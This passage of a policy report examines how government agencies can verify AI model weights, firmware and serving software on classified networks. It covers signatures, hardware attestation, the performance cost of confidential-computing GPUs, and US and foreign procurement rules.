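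Revocation lists usually have an expiry date, so the agency has to decide what happens if a new list is late. If the verifier rejects every machine, one missed delivery could stop all the agency's models from starting. If it keeps accepting the expired list, someone could keep using a stolen key by blocking deliveries. A sensible compromise is a short grace period that triggers an alert and that only a named official can extend. The verifier also needs a reliable clock, because an administrator could make an expired list look current by setting the clock back.

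The October attack on LiteLLM shows how outdated verification data can cause two opposite errors. On 23 October, LiteLLM replaced the key it uses to sign its container images. A verifier with only the old key would reject LiteLLM's new, clean images and accept the malicious one. Deleting the old key would stop the verifier from accepting the malicious image, but older genuine images signed with that key would also fail. An agency that had added its own signature to those older images could keep using them.

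Public transparency logs work partly offline. A log such as Sigstore's arranges its entries in a tree of hashes, so proving that one entry is among a million takes only about 20 hashes, which can be sent with the file. A verifier on the classified network can check this proof if it already has the log's public key. It can't search for later entries, such as another release that a thief signed in the developer's name, so someone outside the network has to watch the public log and send warnings in.

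The agency can also run a private log of its own approvals. In October, the attacker used a third stolen account to delete the pipeline's records, which slowed the investigation, according to Help Net Security. Deleting an entry from an append-only log changes the hash at the top of the log's tree. But an administrator who controlled the log could rebuild the tree without the entry, so a separate office should regularly save the top hash and check later versions against it.

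### When a patch and its reference values arrive weeks apart

Suppose an agency has 100 GPU servers with firmware version 11, and the chipmaker releases version 12 on 1 March to fix a security flaw. The firmware reaches the classified network on 10 March. The reference values come from a different online service, so staff request them separately, and the values don't arrive until 31 March.

If the administrators install version 12 immediately, each GPU will correctly report the new version after restarting. The verifier has no reference values for version 12, so the check will fail and the key server will not release the model's decryption key. The 100 servers will stop working one by one as they restart. Going back to version 11 may be impossible if the update has also burned the fuses that block older firmware.

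The administrators could instead wait until 31 March, but this would leave a publicly known flaw open for another 21 days. Or they could install version 12 on one test server, record its measurements and add them to the verifier's list by hand. This is fairly safe as an emergency measure because the GPU only accepts firmware that its maker has signed. But the agency would be assuming that one machine's measurements were correct, so it should replace them with the official values when those arrive. Turning the check off would be the worst choice, because the key server would then give the model's key to any machine that requested it.

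The reverse order can cause an outage too. If the new values arrive first and staff immediately withdraw version 11, all 100 servers will fail their next check even though they haven't changed.

The agency can avoid most of this by bringing in the firmware, its reference values and the current revocation list as one package, and testing them together on one server. It should then accept both versions while it updates the remaining servers, which takes five weeks at 20 servers a week. During that time the verifier won't block servers that stay on version 11, so the agency should set a date for withdrawing that version.

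### Slow patches and fast discovery

These delays became more serious in 2026, when researchers began finding far more software flaws, largely because they were using AI to look for them. If an intake team can review 20 updates a week and the number arriving doubles from its usual 15 to 30, the backlog grows by ten a week. After 12 weeks, 120 updates are waiting, which is six weeks' work even if no more arrive.

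A copy of LiteLLM from mid-March 2026 would have avoided the malware later that month, but it would also have lacked fixes for at least six flaws that LiteLLM disclosed afterwards. One flaw let an attacker interfere with the database query that checks users' keys, and another could let an outsider reach management functions without logging in.

LiteLLM points out that attackers need a valid key to exploit three of the six vulnerabilities. This requirement offers less protection on a classified network than against strangers on the internet, because the likely attacker is an insider who already has a key. Another of the six, which LiteLLM rated critical, affects only gateways that accept logins from an organisation's own identity system. That feature is off by default, but a large agency would have good reason to turn it on.

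LiteLLM says that AI agents can use a public patch to design an attack before users have had time to upgrade. It plans to give organisations private access to fixes for its most severe flaws before releasing them publicly. An agency that takes two months to import a patch has a strong reason to ask its suppliers for similar early access, though it must then trust code that the public has not yet seen.

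An agency needs a faster route for urgent fixes, but an attacker could label malware as an urgent fix. PyPI notes that two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the cooldown for security updates by default. The fast route should therefore replace the waiting period with closer inspection. A reviewer can compare the old and new source code, which is often a small job for a single fix, and the agency can then build the package itself from the reviewed code. If the agency still can't bring in a fix quickly, administrators can turn off the affected feature or limit who can reach it.

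### What is known to run on classified networks

Most public information about these deployments comes from announcements by the companies and agencies involved. Microsoft said in May 2024 that it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies, where the model could read files but did not learn from them. In November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that Claude models would be available to defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir's software, in an environment approved up to Secret. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, and said agencies were already using them on classified systems.

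The choice of operator affects who can carry out the checks. Los Alamos runs Venado, the supercomputer that hosts OpenAI's o3, so its staff can inspect the machine, control deliveries and decide when to install a patch. An agency using a classified cloud depends on the cloud company for much of this. In the Palantir arrangement, an agency relies on Anthropic for the weights, Amazon for the servers and Palantir for the application, and each company has its own updates to bring in.

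The Pentagon's May 2026 agreements with eight companies show which suppliers it has chosen, but not whether their models are already running. The list of suppliers can also change quickly. During 2026, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified work off Anthropic's models by October, and every replacement model has to go through intake from the beginning.

The announcements give little technical detail and generally don't specify which version of a model is running, how long updates take to arrive or who holds the decryption keys. An outsider can't tell from them whether any of these networks requires a server to pass hardware attestation before loading a model.

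## What does verification cost at scale?

An agency with one server can tolerate almost any delay. An agency with 1,000 GPUs, typically in 125 servers of eight, has to hash the weights whenever a server loads a model, run its GPUs in a protected mode that slows them down, and employ people to deal with machines that fail their checks. Researchers have measured the hashing time and the GPU slowdown fairly well, but there is little public evidence about the staffing.

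### Hashing a terabyte of weights

Hashing is the slow part of checking a signed model because an ordinary hash function such as SHA-256 processes a file in 64-byte blocks and needs the result for one block before it can finish the next. A 64-core CPU can therefore use only one core to hash a single file.

*Sentry* gives a figure for GPT2-XL, an old model with 1.6 billion weights. A CPU takes up to 26 seconds to hash its 8.6-gigabyte file, depending on the hash function, which is about 0.33 gigabytes a second. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take

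1,000 GB ÷ 0.33 GB/s ≈ 3,000 seconds,

or 50 minutes, during which eight GPUs would have nothing to do. Spoczynski and Melara similarly estimate "tens of minutes" for models of nearly that size.

Both papers, published in October 2025, propose hashing on the GPU, which has thousands of small processors. The method cuts the weights into blocks, hashes all the blocks independently, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. With Sentry's blocks of 8,192 bytes, a one-terabyte model has about 122 million blocks and needs 27 rounds of pairing.

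Sentry's fastest version was 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU, with the largest gain for SHA-3 on GPT2-XL. The gain for SHA-256 was smaller, at most 52 times on an A100 GPU, because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. If the 26-second figure was for SHA-3, as seems likely, the GPU processed about 90 gigabytes a second and could hash a terabyte in 11 seconds. But this estimate extrapolates to a model more than 100 times the size of GPT2-XL, the largest model tested.

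The comparison also overstates the GPU's advantage, because the CPU hashed everything in one sequence. Large models usually come in dozens of files, so sixteen cores working on separate files at 0.33 gigabytes a second each could hash a terabyte in about three minutes, if the disks could supply the data that fast. An agency could get most of the speedup this way without new GPU software.

Spoczynski and Melara say, based on theoretical limits, that their design for Intel GPUs cuts verification time for a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds. A fast GPU can read its own memory at 3 terabytes a second, but the link that delivers the weights carries about 32 gigabytes a second, so 100 gigabytes need at least three seconds to arrive. Their CPU estimates vary widely. They expect 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each to take 50 to 100 hours, or 1.4 to 2.8 gigabytes a second, which is several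 times faster than Sentry's CPU figure.

The better argument for hashing the weights in the GPU's memory is security. If the CPU checks the weights and then sends them to the GPU, an attacker may be able to change them in between. Hashing them in the GPU's memory would catch that change.

A tree of hashes gives a different result from an ordinary SHA-256 hash of the same file, so the agency can't compare it with a manifest that lists ordinary hashes. The agency could check the model once at intake with the ordinary hash, then sign its own tree hash and check every later load against that. Another obstacle is that Sentry doesn't support SHA-384 or SHA-512, which the NSA's rules call for. Spoczynski and Melara's design does include SHA-384.

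The computing time lost to verification depends on how often servers load models. If every server restarts once a day and spends 50 minutes hashing, the agency loses 3.5% of its computing time, equivalent to 35 of its 1,000 GPUs. Restarting weekly would reduce the loss to five GPUs, and restarting daily with the three-minute method would reduce it to two.

Training data is harder to check because a training program shuffles it and may mix several suppliers' files. Sentry handles this by hashing each sample together with a number for that sample, then adding up the hashes. The total doesn't depend on the order of the samples, so the program can keep a running total for each supplier and compare it with the signed value at the end. On the CPU, these checks took 41% of the preparation time for a small image dataset and 76% for a text dataset. On the GPU, they took 13% and 5%.

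### Why confidential mode slows a GPU

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same workloads with and without protection on one server with eight B200 GPUs. The protected runs used both the GPUs' confidential mode and an Intel TDX virtual machine. Inference (running a finished model to answer requests) lost about 1 to 3% of its throughput when they configured the software well and 30 to 40% when they didn't. Training lost 10 to 13%. They did not measure attestation or start-up time. Both work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from a low figure.

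The GPU's arithmetic runs at almost full speed in confidential mode. The losses come from communication, and they have two causes.

**A fixed cost per command** arises because the CPU has to tell the GPU what to do, one calculation at a time, over an encrypted channel. Sending a command took 3.45 microseconds with protection off and 15.7 with it on, a difference of about 12.25. In a test with vLLM, producing the next token for each of eight requests took about 185 commands:

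185 × 12.25 microseconds ≈ 2.27 milliseconds

The measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79. Output fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens a second, a loss of 33%.

Engineers can avoid most of this slowdown by recording a sequence of commands on the GPU and replaying it with one command. In an artificial test with 181 commands per step, confidential mode made each step take 141% longer when the CPU sent the commands separately, but only 4% longer when it replayed them with one command. Serving more users at once also helps, because each command then does more work.

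A related delay occurs after each step, when the GPU sends the new token back. Normally the CPU prepares the next step while the copy is in progress. In confidential mode, the program has to wait for the copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle until the next step is ready. On an unmodified version of SGLang, another serving program, this reduced a small model's throughput by 34 to 39%. Moving the copy to a separate thread, together with other patches, reduced the loss to under 1% on a larger model.

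In June 2026 that change was not yet standard in released versions of serving software. An agency that brought an ordinary release onto its classified network could therefore lose a third of its capacity, and would have to put more patches through intake to recover it.

**Encrypted traffic between GPUs** is the second cause. When GPUs shared a model, encrypting the results they exchanged cut bandwidth by 10 to 18% and increased the delay for a small message from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. Software can't remove this overhead, but using fewer GPUs per copy of the model reduces it. A large model lost about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four, and the four GPUs produced 94% as much output as the eight.

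The loss also depends on the length of the answer, because processing a prompt creates heavy traffic between GPUs, while each step of generating the answer creates little. With 1,024-token prompts, the loss fell from 14% for 256-token answers to about 1% for 2,048-token answers.

The analyst's request from the opening section has a relatively high overhead. Forty field reports of 800 tokens each make a 32,000-token prompt, and a list of contradictions might need only 256 tokens. Asad and Grunseid tested almost exactly these lengths on four GPUs and lost 14.5%. That test had some optimisations switched off, so a live service would probably lose less. They also tested another model, divided among GPUs in a way that avoids much of the traffic, and lost only 2%. Still, an agency that mostly summarises long documents should not plan on the figure of 1 to 3%.

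### Why other tests give different figures

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports performance losses of 1 to 7.5% on its B300 GPUs, using patched software. Two other companies measured much larger losses. Yin and Wang (2026), of Phala, found a 13 to 27% loss when serving language models on Blackwell GPUs, although plain matrix multiplication ran at 99.8% of normal speed. They also attribute the loss to the link between the CPU and the GPU.

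Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, describe tests by Tinfoil, which runs models in TEEs for its customers. The time between tokens rose by as little as 1% with serving software adapted for confidential mode, but with unmodified vLLM it rose by about 30% under heavy load and more than 100% under light load. They suggest planning for a performance loss of 25 to 30% on fully loaded Blackwell GPUs and 14% on older Hopper GPUs. This estimate is more believable than a company's low estimate of its own product's overhead, since Tinfoil has no reason to exaggerate the loss.

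The main academic study, *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025), is older. It ran Llama 2 with seven billion weights on a single rented H100 and found losses of 4 to 8%, which were smallest on large batches and long prompts. Because the models and software were different, this result does not show that Blackwell is more efficient than Hopper. Blackwell lost more when Verma and Drean ran the same unmodified software on both generations.

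Schambach and colleagues measured a loss of 35 to 63% on a single H200, also with a small model. Their prompts and answers were only 128 tokens long, so the fixed overhead was spread over little computation.

Chrapek and colleagues also tested TEEs on CPUs without a GPU. Intel's TEEs reduced throughput by roughly 4 to 10% on a single processor. With two processors in one server, TDX reduced it by 12 to 24%, partly because the link between them is encrypted and partly because TDX placed data in the wrong processor's memory. The confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token as the confidential CPU at the smallest batch size and about the same at a batch of 128, so the CPU could still be the better purchase for a small model serving a few people.

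The table converts these results into lost GPUs, assuming that every server in the fleet loses the same share as the test machine.

| Source | GPU and work | Throughput lost | GPUs lost from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, well-configured inference | 1–3% | 10–30 |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, badly configured inference | 30–40% | 300–400 |
| NVIDIA | B300, inference with patched software | 1–7.5% | 10–75 |
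| Yin and Wang | Blackwell, inference | 13–27% | 130–270 |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100, inference with a small model | 4–8% | 40–80 |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200, inference with a small model and short texts | 35–63% | 350–630 |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, training | 10–13% | 100–130 |
| Verma and Drean | H200 and B300, fine-tuning | 18–32% | 180–320 |

Replacing the lost output takes slightly more GPUs than the table shows, because the added GPUs also run in confidential mode. To do the work of 1,000 GPUs, an agency needs 1,000 ÷ 0.87, or about 1,149, after a 13% loss and 1,667 after a 40% loss. Chrapek and colleagues price their H100 at about $30,000, so the 40 to 80 GPUs in their row would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million, not including servers.

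Electricity use follows the same pattern. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode doesn't increase power draw, but a GPU that runs slower takes longer to do the same work. In their worst inference test, power fell from 687 to 543 watts while output fell from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens a second, so each token took about 29% more energy. In a well-configured test, the energy per token hardly changed.

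### Training across many servers

The two sets of training results differ partly because the teams ran different workloads. Verma and Drean fine-tuned existing models, losing 18 to 21% when they retrained all the weights and 30 to 32% with LoRA, which trains only an adapter. LoRA involves less arithmetic per step but nearly as many commands and transfers, so the fixed overhead makes up a larger share. Most agencies are more likely to adapt a model than to train one from scratch, so the higher figures are probably more relevant to them. Number format also matters. One of Asad and Grunseid's training runs lost 20% when it used 8-bit arithmetic, because the calculations got faster but the encrypted exchanges did not.

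All these tests used a single server. The table's training rows therefore describe 125 separate jobs on eight GPUs each, and one job across 1,000 GPUs could be much slower. Servers in a training cluster normally use RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. Confidential mode blocks this, so data must go from the GPU to the CPU, across the network to another server's CPU, and then to that server's GPU.

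Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes a second between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 without protection. For a model with 70 billion weights, one full set of updates at two bytes each is 140 gigabytes. Sending it from one machine to another would take 47 seconds at the confidential rate, compared with 3.5 seconds without protection. A training run exchanges updates many thousands of times, so its GPUs could spend most of their time waiting. Encrypting the network traffic as well would slow these transfers further.

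TDISP, the standard for direct access to protected memory, should eventually remove much of this delay if network cards support it too. No one appears to have published measurements of a confidential training run across hundreds of servers. Until someone does, an agency that wants to train a large model on classified data has good reason to rely on a guarded building instead of confidential mode.

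### Starting servers and finding faults

Attestation is quick. Schambach and colleagues ran it 100 times on a machine with one H200, and checking the CPU and GPU together took 1.16 seconds on average. The verifier was on the same computer, so this figure excludes network delays. At that speed, a verifier checking 125 servers one after another would finish in about two and a half minutes. NVIDIA notes that attestation typically happens once, at start-up, and doesn't delay individual requests.

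Copying the weights takes longer in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes a second to each GPU at best, because a single CPU core encrypts all the data for that GPU. At that rate, eight GPUs sharing a one-terabyte model would each receive their 125 gigabytes in 12.5 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds at the 51.6 gigabytes a second they measured without protection. The difference matters little for a server that runs for weeks, but more for a service that keeps swapping models in and out. No public source seems to report how long a large fleet of confidential GPU servers takes to restart.

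Faults are harder to investigate in confidential mode. NVIDIA's profiling software shows engineers which calculations take the most time, but its GPU tracing turns off in this mode because detailed timings could reveal protected data. The GPU's usual timers also become unreliable and can give negative times. Some programs time several versions of a calculation and use the fastest, so wrong timings can lead them to choose a slower version, which slows the service.

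An engineer can try to reproduce the fault on an unprotected server with invented data, but faults that depend on the real documents or on confidential mode may not appear. Measurements can also be wrong. Asad and Grunseid first recorded a 16% loss on a workload when the actual loss was 2%, because an earlier test had left the GPU in an abnormal state, so they restarted the server before each later run.

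### Keeping the reference values right

Somebody has to compile the reference values and keep them current. *Trusting the Cloud-Native Edge* (2024) describes how an administrator of Keylime, an open-source attestation program, enrols each machine with its own set of known good values. Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* advises creating the list of approved files on an encrypted, air-gapped computer, because an attacker who could edit the list could approve malware.

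The number of possible software combinations grows quickly when several components are being updated at once. Suppose a fleet partway through its updates has two versions of the bootloader, three of the kernel and four of the serving software. A register that records all three in turn could end with any of 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 correct values. A verifier that instead checks each entry in the machine's measurement log needs only 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 hashes, but it would accept all 24 combinations, including any that the agency had never tested.

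Vendors support only some combinations of hardware and software. For the mode that protects eight Hopper GPUs together, NVIDIA requires driver release 570 or later and firmware 1.7.0 or later. Its announcement lists Ubuntu 25.04 for AMD servers and a patched Ubuntu 24.04 for Intel servers. An agency whose security office has approved a different operating system would need a new approval before turning on the protection.

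Even specialists have trouble getting a complete set of values. The verifier that Schambach and colleagues used did not recognise all of the H200's measurements, so they skipped the unknown ones to finish their tests. An agency in the same position would have to choose between rejecting uncompromised machines and leaving part of the GPU unchecked.

### False alarms in a large fleet

Machines can fail attestation even when nobody has attacked them. *PRA-TLS* (2026) cites experiments by Ruffin and colleagues in which unexpected operating-system updates made uncompromised machines fail Keylime's checks. The same team also found five ways for an attacker to avoid detection.

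An automatic response makes a false alarm more disruptive. In *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019), researchers ran a script that was not on a server's approved list. Keylime detected it in under a second, and the system cut the server off from the others about three seconds after the violation. That speed works well against malware, but the server would have been cut off just as fast if an administrator had forgotten to list a harmless script.

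Suppose an agency has 10,000 GPUs in 1,250 servers, checks every server once an hour, and gets a false alarm in one check out of 10,000. (That rate is invented, because no operator seems to have published one for a GPU fleet.) The agency makes 30,000 checks a day and gets three false alarms a day, or about 1,100 a year. If attackers alter two servers a year and the checks catch both, about one alarm in 550 is real. Staff who have investigated hundreds of harmless failures may dismiss a real one.

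Investigating the alarms at two hours each would take about 2,200 hours a year, somewhat more than one full-time job. Little computing capacity would be lost. If each failed server were offline for four hours, an average of four GPUs would be unavailable at any given time.

Repeating a failed check would remove alarms caused by a network fault, but not those caused by a missing reference value, because the machine would return the same measurement again. Only updating the verifier before the machine prevents that second kind of alarm.

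Failures that happen together are more dangerous than scattered ones. If an automatic update reached a fifth of the servers overnight, before its hashes reached the verifier, 250 servers and 2,000 GPUs could go offline at once. The agency could require a person's approval before the system disconnects more than, say, ten servers in an hour. However, an attacker who controlled the update system could also make many servers fail together, and the limit would then keep altered machines running while someone decided what to do. A reasonable compromise would be to stop sending new documents and keys to the affected servers immediately, but shut them down only after a person approves.

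### Cleared staff and older GPUs

On a classified network, the people who investigate these alarms need security clearances and knowledge of firmware, GPUs and cryptography. Keeping one such person on duty at all hours takes about five employees, since a week has 168 hours and people take leave. A vendor's engineers may be unable to help if they lack clearance or the agency can't send them its logs. There seem to be no public figures for how many staff a verified GPU fleet needs on a classified network, but their salaries could easily exceed the cost of the 10 to 30 GPUs lost in well-configured inference.

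Losing the use of older hardware may cost even more. NVIDIA's widely used A100 has no confidential mode, as Chrapek and colleagues point out, and no update can add it. If 400 of an agency's 1,000 GPUs are A100s, requiring confidential mode for all sensitive work would immediately make those 400 unavailable for it. The agency could move them to less sensitive work, or keep them in a guarded building where it trusts the administrators. Their servers could still use measured boot and check model signatures, but the GPUs could not attest themselves or encrypt traffic to and from the CPU.

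Agencies buying new equipment have little evidence about how the next generation will perform. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes performance on its Rubin architecture as "comparable to unencrypted models" but gives no measurements. A buyer could make payment depend on a test of its own workload, with confidential mode on and off, using the serving software it has approved.

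## What do governments require of AI suppliers?

An agency can write any of these checks into its own contracts, but it has to know what to ask for and persuade the supplier to agree. Common rules would save each agency that work. Governments have published much advice and ordered several sets of rules to be written, but almost no binding rules mention signed models, provenance records or hardware attestation.

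### Advice from eight countries

Australia's cyber agency wrote the broadest guidance. It issued a revised version in March 2026 with the US NSA and agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The guidance is not binding; it lets each organisation decide which measures to prioritise and suggests questions to ask suppliers. The New Zealand copy, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, divides the supply chain into data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services.

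The advice on models is for organisations to choose file formats that hold only weights and can't run code, check hashes or signatures, and prefer models with a bill of materials that lists the sources of the training data. They should also keep a register of the exact versions they have approved and test each model before and during use.

Two of the recommendations need care. One is to prune a model (remove some of its weights) or fine-tune it to disrupt any malware hidden in the weights. Either step changes the file, so the agency has to test the altered model and sign it again. The other is to use reproducible builds, in which the developer supplies components and instructions, and the user builds the model and compares checksums. This can work for converting a model to another format, but it is rarely practical for training a large one.

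For software, the guidance recommends signatures or provenance tracking, malware scans, a bill of materials and minimal permissions. Its one paragraph on hardware recommends signed drivers and firmware, verified boot, logging and a separate network for management traffic. The guidance never mentions hardware attestation, so an agency could follow all of it and still release its model weights to a server whose state it had never checked remotely. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a summary of the March changes, lists new sections on testing models and quarantining data but no change to the hardware section.

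### Two orders in the 2026 defence law

The main US requirements come from the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), Congress's annual defence policy law. Two sections of the fiscal 2026 act, enacted on 18 December 2025, deal with AI security. Both are orders to the secretary of defense and do not directly bind suppliers.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must address threats including tampered models, supply chain attacks and "model serialization attacks", such as malicious pickle files. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. Congress left the choice of remedies to the department, so a policy that never mentioned signatures could still comply. The section also ordered a review of the department's current practices, with a report to the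 armed services committees by 31 August 2026.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) matters more to suppliers because its requirements are meant to end up in contracts. The defence secretary must develop a security framework for the AI that the department acquires, then require suppliers to follow it by amending the defence contracting rules (DFARS) or by similar means. The rules would apply to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such AI under an agreement with the department. They would protect source code, weights, training methods, data and the software used to evaluate a model.

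The section 1513 framework must cover insiders, theft, tampering, poisoned data and counterfeit parts. (A Congressional Research Service summary mistakenly puts the last two under section 1512.) Its strictest requirements must give the most capable AI systems protection similar to that of national security systems. This is probably the best legal basis for requiring attestation before a server gets a model's key, though the section doesn't mention attestation. The section's list of protected items also omits chips and firmware. A supplier could argue that they aren't covered, although the list is not exhaustive and a duty to address counterfeit parts makes little sense if hardware is excluded.

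The section would not apply to everyone who shapes a model. The contractor selling FieldSum-8B, the summarising model discussed earlier, would have to follow the rules as a developer, but the company that made the underlying open-weight model would not unless it had its own agreement with the department.

This gap also affects Section 1532 of the same law, which bars the department from using models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, without a waiver. If a contractor renamed and fine-tuned a DeepSeek model, the department would need training records or a lineage test to detect this. Sections 1512 and 1513 don't specifically require either.

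### What has the Pentagon published?

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public copy of the section 1512 policy, the section 1513 framework, the August report or the section 1513 status update due on 16 June. Suppliers can't prepare for the rules until they see them. The department may still have met its deadlines, because the reports go to congressional committees and neither section requires publication.

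Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework itself. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the department's existing certification scheme for contractors began with the fiscal 2020 defence law and became final only in autumn 2025. At that pace, the AI rules would become final in late 2031.

Congress wants the AI framework to extend the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) or similar schemes as far as feasible. CMMC checks how contractors protect sensitive unclassified information on their own systems. For most such information, it uses 110 controls from a NIST standard, SP 800-171, on matters such as access and incident response. A contractor could meet all 110 and still deliver an unsigned model with no training records, because the controls apply to the contractor's network and not to its product. CMMC would therefore be a sensible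 basis for rules against the theft of weights from a supplier, but it would need a different kind of test to check the file the department receives.

CMMC has also lost much of its force. On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended its second phase, which would have started on 10 November and required many contractors to pass an independent assessment before winning a contract. Contractors must still assess themselves, affirm their compliance every year and report cyber incidents within 72 hours, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026). If the Pentagon added AI requirements to CMMC now, suppliers would mostly check their own compliance. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term reforms by 27 October.

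### The contract terms that do exist

Two sets of contract terms for language models appeared in autumn 2026, but neither came from section 1513. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for many federal agencies, issued a clause that took effect on 19 October and applies to language models that receive or produce government data. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) reports that the clause covers notices of model changes and security incidents, and that contractors must pass certain duties on to subcontractors. A contractor is responsible even if another company controls the model.

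The notices of changes address one of the four fears in the opening section, that a supplier might alter a model without the government knowing, but the agency still depends on the supplier to tell it. The contractor can also use "attestations" from subcontractors to show that it chose them carefully. In this case, attestations are written statements from companies, not signed reports from hardware.

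The Pentagon's new contract terms implement a presidential order on "unbiased AI" and concern the content of models' answers. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that contractors have 15 business days to respond to a notice that an output may have broken the rules on accuracy or neutrality. Officials may also ask how a supplier trained and evaluated a model. The supplier's response could provide some useful information on provenance, though the agency would have to trust the supplier's documents. The guidance came about ten months after the White House budget office's memorandum on the subject, so the department can write AI contract terms much faster than it wrote CMMC.

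The NSA's rules on quantum-resistant signatures are also binding, but they govern which algorithms national security systems use and don't require a supplier to sign its model.

### Can the Pentagon verify a model in 30 days?

The House's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would create a framework for deploying AI quickly and a programme for reporting AI incidents. It is not yet law. The House passed the bill on 22 July, but the Senate has not passed its own version. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported in mid-November that committee staff were negotiating a compromise, and that both bills will expire if Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027. Talks were still going on in late November, according to Huber (2026), in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?*

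The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the subcommittee text from May, sets out both programmes. The deployment framework would aim to put new AI systems on the Pentagon's shared platforms, at several classification levels, within 30 days of their public release. It calls for adversarial testing, supply chain risk assessments and a register of each system's version history, and would speed up approval by reusing earlier security paperwork. It would have to fit with the policy and framework that the 2026 law ordered. On 4 June, the full committee approved a bill containing the deployment framework, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

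Most cryptographic checks would easily fit into 30 days, since hashing even a one-terabyte model takes less than an hour. A deadline might even encourage suppliers to sign their bundles, because a signed bundle with a complete bill of materials would probably get through intake sooner.

Other parts of verification would be harder to fit in. A supplier that kept no attested records during training could not produce them afterwards. A new model might also need newer GPU firmware. In the earlier example of 100 servers, the reference values for new firmware took 30 days to reach the classified network, which would use up the whole period. Testing for hidden behaviour has no natural end, so it is the step that staff under pressure would be most likely to cut short.

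When a model is updated, the servers and network around it may not have changed, so it makes sense to reuse their security paperwork. But the updated model has new weights and may behave differently. Each approval should therefore include the model's hash, so that no one can apply the old version's test results to a new version unnoticed.

The Pentagon's AI strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). The department has set up a "Barrier Removal Board" to deal with anything that slows its use of AI. Kraus thinks Congress and the Pentagon agree more about cybersecurity than about other kinds of AI safety, so the security rules may fare better than the rest. Even so, section 1513 directs the secretary to weigh the benefits of any security requirement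 against the drawbacks of slowing AI down.

MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the bill the House passed still included the incident programme. Under the May text, the department would have to require that AI incidents and vulnerabilities be reported promptly to one official. Contractors and subcontractors could report problems in good faith without retaliation. The definition of a vulnerability includes a weakness in a "related component" that could compromise a system's integrity, so an attack like TEE.fail would probably count. If a problem needed a department-wide response, the department would have to confirm that any mitigations were in place before operational use continued.

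A separate Senate bill would put duties directly on companies that have AI deals worth $100 million or more and meet other conditions, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. These suppliers would have to disclose who can access their model weights, report national security incidents such as stolen weights within 72 hours, and certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. The Pentagon would learn much more about its suppliers' security, but most of the information would come from the suppliers.

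### Europe and South Korea

The European Union's binding product rules largely exclude the systems discussed here. Its AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attacks such as data and model poisoning, but exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Cyber Resilience Act, due to apply in full from December 2027, requires makers of digital products to draw up a software bill of materials. It exempts products made exclusively for defence or designed specifically to handle classified information. A defence ministry that buys an ordinary commercial server should still benefit, because the maker has to follow the rules for its other customers. However, the maker doesn't have to publish the bill of materials, so the ministry would need to ask for it in the contract.

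South Korea has gone further on provenance, though only in its contest for domestic AI developers. Its rule for models trained "from scratch" called for verified evidence of how the weights were produced, which the US texts do not require. The dispute over Naver's vision encoder shows that a vague rule can cause trouble.

### A common baseline or more paperwork?

Supporters of mandates want one set of rules because suppliers already face several. The Pentagon holds contractors to the second revision of SP 800-171, while a government-wide rule proposed in June 2026 would require the third, according to National Law Review's *CUI, FOCI, Quantum, and CMMC* (2026). Voluntary practice has also left large gaps, since few models on public sites are fully signed. Crowell & Moring expects the Pentagon's rules could become a standard for the wider market because the department buys so much.

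Some contractors also want independent checks. In a Redspin survey, 75% of respondents still saw value in the suspended CMMC certification beyond winning contracts, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. This evidence is weak because Redspin carries out CMMC assessments and companies that have already paid for certification have a reason to defend it.

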